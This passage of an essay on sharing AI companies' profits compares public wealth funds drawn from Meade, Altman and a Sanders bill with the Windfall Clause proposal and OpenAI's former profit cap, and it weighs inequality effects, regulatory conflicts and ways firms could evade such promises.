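Meade preferred to go more slowly, using his annual wealth tax to run a steady budget surplus so that the state's saving would replace what the rich no longer saved. Altman's yearly levy is closer to this gradual approach, and he wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the rate. The levy would still be heavy, taking about 42% of a shareholder's return if shares earn 6% a year. It would also lose the saving Meade was counting on, since people could spend what the fund gave them. The saving would continue if the fund kept the shares.

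How much any of these funds would reduce inequality depends on its share of all capital. Equal dividends affect incomes the same way equal accounts do, so the table again applies Meade's formula, with a labor share of 50%.

| Public share of all capital | How it might come about | Richest 5%'s share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No fund | 41.5% |
| 4% | The Sanders bill at present values | about 40% |
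| 22% | A 2.5% yearly levy on all capital, kept for ten years | about 35% |
| 50% | The state takes half of everything | about 26% |

The 4% is approximate, and compares the fund's $7 trillion with the net worth of American households, which is more than $170 trillion. Owning half of the AI companies would mean owning about half of all capital only if those companies came to own nearly everything, which is the future Sanders is worried about. By Meade's measure of net ownership, the fund would also have to be set against the federal debt. The government owes investors more than $30 trillion, so $7 trillion in shares would offset less than a quarter of it.

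The fund might also have trouble keeping its stake. Schena describes AI companies as "high-growth and cash-hungry", and such companies often pay no dividends. The fund would then have to sell a twentieth of its shares every year to make its 5% payment, and after ten years its stake in each company would have fallen from half to 30%. It could use its votes to demand dividends instead, but then the companies would have less to invest.

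### The state as both shareholder and regulator

A government that profits from AI companies has a reason to regulate them gently. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises regulatory conflicts over a much smaller stake, which OpenAI would have given voluntarily. The American Action Forum worries about nearly the opposite, that a government role in the boardroom would slow innovation. Both concerns could prove right under different presidents, since presidents would nominate the commissioners.

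Part of this conflict already exists. The corporate income tax takes 21% of profits, so the federal government gains when AI companies do well even if it owns no shares. The bill would add votes and a payment that every household would notice. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, each person would lose about $100 a year. Most people would probably accept that for a rule they thought important. They might not if the dividend were large enough to live on, so the conflict would get worse as the fund became more successful.

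Altman thinks it is good for everyone to want share prices to rise, though he says the government would have to balance this against protecting the environment and human rights. A diversified fund would have a somewhat better incentive than one that owned only AI companies, because harm to other businesses would lower the value of its other shares. Norway mostly avoids regulating companies it owns by investing its fund abroad. The United States could not do the same and still own shares in its leading AI companies.

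Meade's proposal to hold shares without managing firms would remove much of the conflict, but it would also leave AI companies under the control of whoever runs them now. Citizens would have little more power over those companies than a UBI would give them. It seems better to set safety rules by law and let citizens elect the people who cast the fund's votes, so that the government in office controls the rules but not the shares.

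### What happens if AI shares crash

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who relied on the dividend would also lose income. If the shares fell by half, they would get $500 instead of $1,000. In his early work, Meade wanted to raise the social dividend in slumps to support spending, whereas a dividend tied to share prices would tend to fall in slumps.

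A fund of AI shares does have the advantage of paying most when AI companies take the largest part of the economy's income. If AI disappoints and the shares collapse, more people will still have their wages. The bad case is that AI replaces workers but competition keeps AI companies' profits low. The gains would then go to customers, landowners and the businesses that use AI, and a fund limited to AI companies would miss them. OpenAI's diversified fund and Altman's tax on land would each capture some of these gains.

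### Governments that need their citizens less

Governments funded by oil can more easily ignore their people because they do not depend on them for taxes. Political scientists have long argued that this helps autocrats stay in power. A government funded by the profits of a few AI companies might also ignore its people, particularly if the economy no longer needed most people's work. Norway avoided this problem, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

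Taxing AI profits instead of owning shares would not solve the problem, because the money would still come from the same few companies. It matters more whether citizens have a secure right to the money. Under the Sanders bill, the money would go to the Treasury first. Alaska's experience is not encouraging. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the state's dividend, and the state supreme court upheld the veto in 2017.

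A constitutional right to the dividend would be harder to override, but people with no other income would still depend on the state to honor it. Meade wanted private property alongside the social dividend partly for this reason. A government could combine the two by keeping half the shares from a yearly levy in a public fund and putting the rest into individual accounts. At Altman's rate of 2.5%, the fund would own about 11% of each company after ten years, and citizens would own another 11% if they had sold none.

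## Profits promised by AI firms: the Windfall Clause and voluntary stakes

Individual accounts and public funds both need a government willing to set them up. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a commitment that AI firms could make on their own. Well before it had any prospect of enormous profits, a firm would sign a binding contract to donate part of them if they ever came.

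The amount depends on the firm's annual pre-tax profits as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the economy grows. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
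|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The firm would pay just under 10% of its profits. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so on this schedule payments would begin at profits of about $120 billion a year. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. A few of the largest technology companies now earn enough too, but at the 1% rate they would owe very little. The 20% rate would begin at profits of about $1.2 trillion, and no company has come near that.

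Unlike Meade's social dividend, the Clause would pay nothing in ordinary years. It would give the public a claim on exceptional profits but no shares or votes. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their proposal shares AI profits without sharing control of AI. They considered a fund that would immediately buy shares in AI companies and give everyone votes they could not sell, but they expected directors to resist it. Firms would also bear the cost of that fund from the start.

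### Why an early promise is cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what signing would cost a firm that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning those $5 trillion profits from 2060 onward and then owing $488 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the present cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They multiply by 0.9 for each year. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

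The estimated cost is far more sensitive to the firm's odds of earning such profits. If the firm had a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, their method would put the cost at about $170 billion. They recognized that firms would become less willing to sign as a windfall came closer, and called the project time-sensitive.

The legal argument also depends on signing early. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can give the company's money to charity if the gift is reasonable and they believe it serves the company's interests. Courts have used the tax deduction limit, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide to what is reasonable. A payment under the Clause could exceed that limit, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the directors by the expected cost when they signed. They compare the Clause to the stock options that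 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them, but that does not mean the board was reckless to grant them.

This defense is good for a firm with a small chance of a windfall but weak for a firm that expects a windfall soon, so the firms whose signatures would be worth most have the most trouble justifying them to shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have somewhat more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests.

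Investors might still prefer a rival that had not signed, which O'Keefe and colleagues call a valid concern. Their best answer is to let the firm pay in shares instead of cash, so it could still raise money by offering new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim to the windfall. They worry less that the Clause would discourage innovation, because they think windfall profits are too unlikely to make up much of a firm's present value. That is doubtful for an AI start-up, whose investors may be paying mainly for a small chance of enormous profits. But even if all of a firm's value came from the $5 trillion outcome, the Clause would take only about a tenth of it.

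Bova, Müller and Harack modeled firms racing to build very powerful AI in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). They found that signing the clause often benefits the firms, particularly when the race is dangerous, and that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. Signing can therefore be rational, but real firms may not see the dangers or the payoffs as the model assumes.

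No AI company appears to have adopted a windfall clause.

### Getting out of the promise

Some ways of evading the Clause are easy to block. The contract can bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. The company also could not empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because the law requires it to allow for its debts before paying shareholders.

Reinvestment is a harder problem because research spending counts as a cost. A firm that spent nearly all its revenue on developing the next model would report little profit while becoming much more valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to be able to reinvest sensibly, but they leave the accounting rules for later work. They suggest basing payments on a company's market value instead of its profit. Managers cannot push down market value without upsetting shareholders, but a firm could then owe money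 in a year when it made no profit.

*The Windfall Clause* also argues that a firm would gain nothing by selling its AI to a company that had not signed the clause, because the sale price would count as profit. This argument works if everyone already knows that the AI will produce a windfall. But a firm that sold early for $1 trillion would owe less than $9 billion at today's world output, because the whole price would fall below the 20% bracket.

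The AI researcher Jan Leike raised a more general problem in a 2020 critique, published later as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. The people drafting the contract might have $10 million to spend, while a firm trying to escape a $10 trillion payment could spend a million times as much looking for a loophole. Leike could not think of a court case nearly that unequal. He put the ratio below 1,000 to 1 in the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners who mostly represented themselves. His figures are hypothetical, and the illustrative schedule would charge his imaginary firm about $2 trillion rather than $10 trillion, but the firm would still have a very large incentive to avoid paying. One reader replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, and that the judge and the facts then matter more.

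Even a contract without loopholes may be cheaper to break than to honor. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, warns that if a firm broke the agreement shortly before its windfall arrived, a judge might regard the future profits as too speculative and award little compensation. Courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique, so the analysis recommends promising a special class of shares instead of money. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested something similar, with a charity holding bonds that convert into shares once profits reach the threshold. This would also bring the Clause closer to Meade's proposals, because the public's side would own capital, although O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the shares to carry no votes.

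None of this helps much if the firm has become powerful enough to influence lawmakers and judges. Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI make this objection in CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution*. They would rather spread computing power, skills and shares in AI companies before wealth becomes so concentrated. But they understate what the Clause would collect. They say a firm with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but 1.81% is the donation as a share of world output, which is about 18% of the firm's profits.

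O'Keefe and colleagues concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. They suggest choosing courts in stable countries, making the firm pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the charity access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

### If many firms share the gains

The Clause could also fail even if every firm complied with it. Suppose 20 AI firms each earn profits equal to 0.9% of world output. Their combined profits would equal 18% of world output, but they would owe less than 1% of those profits, or about $190 billion at today's output. A single firm earning the same total would owe 32%, or about $7 trillion.

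Competition might pass some of the gains on to customers, but 20 very profitable firms could still leave most people without much income from property. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that they designed the Clause only for a windfall and that other policies should deal with the rest. That is reasonable, but the Clause therefore cannot replace Meade's remedies, which apply to capital however many firms own it.

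Governments might also intervene before a firm reaches the threshold. CIP notes that the revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, and that the government later broke it up. Breaking up an AI monopoly could move its successors into lower brackets and reduce what they owed.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's former limit on investors' returns was the closest thing to a windfall clause at a leading AI company. From 2019, its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

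OpenAI removed the caps in its October 2025 restructuring and gave investors and employees ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation now has a large stake even if OpenAI never earns a windfall, and the warrant keeps part of the original idea. But the nonprofit would have received nearly all of the most extreme profits under the caps, and it gave up that claim when such profits looked more plausible than they had in 2019. OpenAI negotiated the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware rather than simply ignoring its promise. The promise was weak because the organization entitled to the excess profits also controlled the company, which needed new investors.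 A windfall clause would be safer if the recipient were independent of the firm and could not waive the payment on its own.

### Voluntary gifts of shares

OpenAI has since discussed giving shares to the public through the US government. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company offered to donate a stake of 1% to 5% to start a public wealth fund and had been talking to White House officials for more than a year. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, President Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, but no legal mechanism existed for this. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, found the details still unsettled in early June. On July 2, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration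 5% stake* (2026) still described the talks as early. No agreement appears to have followed.

At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would give each person about $6. But the public would own the shares immediately, and the Windfall Clause would collect less than 5% of a company's profits until those profits reached about 1.3% of world output, or $1.5 trillion a year at present.

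Brad Gerstner, a technology investor who campaigned for what became Trump Accounts, has also proposed that companies voluntarily give away shares. If OpenAI divided 5% of its stock among the roughly 70 million children who have had Trump Accounts since the Treasury's automatic enrollment in October 2026, each would get about $600. Because the accounts can hold only index funds, either someone would have to sell the shares first or Congress would have to change the rules.

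A company cannot easily take back shares it has handed over, but further gifts are hard to secure because a company that becomes rich later owes nothing. Trammell and Ho describe a world in which the owners of the machines keep giving every year because each would stop cooperating with any owner who stopped giving. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

Companies have more reason to be generous when they fear something worse. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare in 1946. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

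### One country or the whole world

The Clause is meant to benefit humanity, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would hand out the money. Experts could make grants to the most effective projects, or a Windfall Trust could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary, close to a worldwide version of Meade's social dividend. Voters would have less control over either arrangement than they have over a government's budget. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest electing some of the people in charge, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause.

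The $488 billion in the example would come to $49 per person per year if divided equally among about 10 billion people, or about $1,300 if divided among some 365 million Americans. The Sanders bill and OpenAI's proposed fund are both meant for Americans. A national government can hardly be expected to do otherwise, but $49 would help someone in extreme poverty far more than it would help most Americans.

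Meade thought that Mauritius would have to develop manufacturing to employ its growing population, and that cheap labor would be its only advantage at first. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI may close off this route to development. A poor country that relies on cheap labor could lose its best source of jobs without owning any of the companies whose AI replaced its workers, and an American wealth fund would pay its citizens nothing.

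Meade's program was national, and he wanted liberal countries to adopt similar policies because he worried about emigration. He cited Sweden, which already had progressive taxes on wealth, gifts and bequests in 1964, as evidence that such taxes were possible. Sweden's later experience also supports his worry. Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, left in 1973, and Sweden abolished its taxes on gifts and inheritances in 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007, partly because of concern that capital was leaving.

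A company that had signed the Clause could not escape it by moving abroad, because the contract would still apply. But its investors and employees could leave for a rival that had not signed, so firms would also have to coordinate. One solution would be a clause that takes effect only when the leading firms in both the United States and China have signed. O'Keefe and colleagues, none of whom is an expert in Chinese company law, found that it encourages corporate giving.
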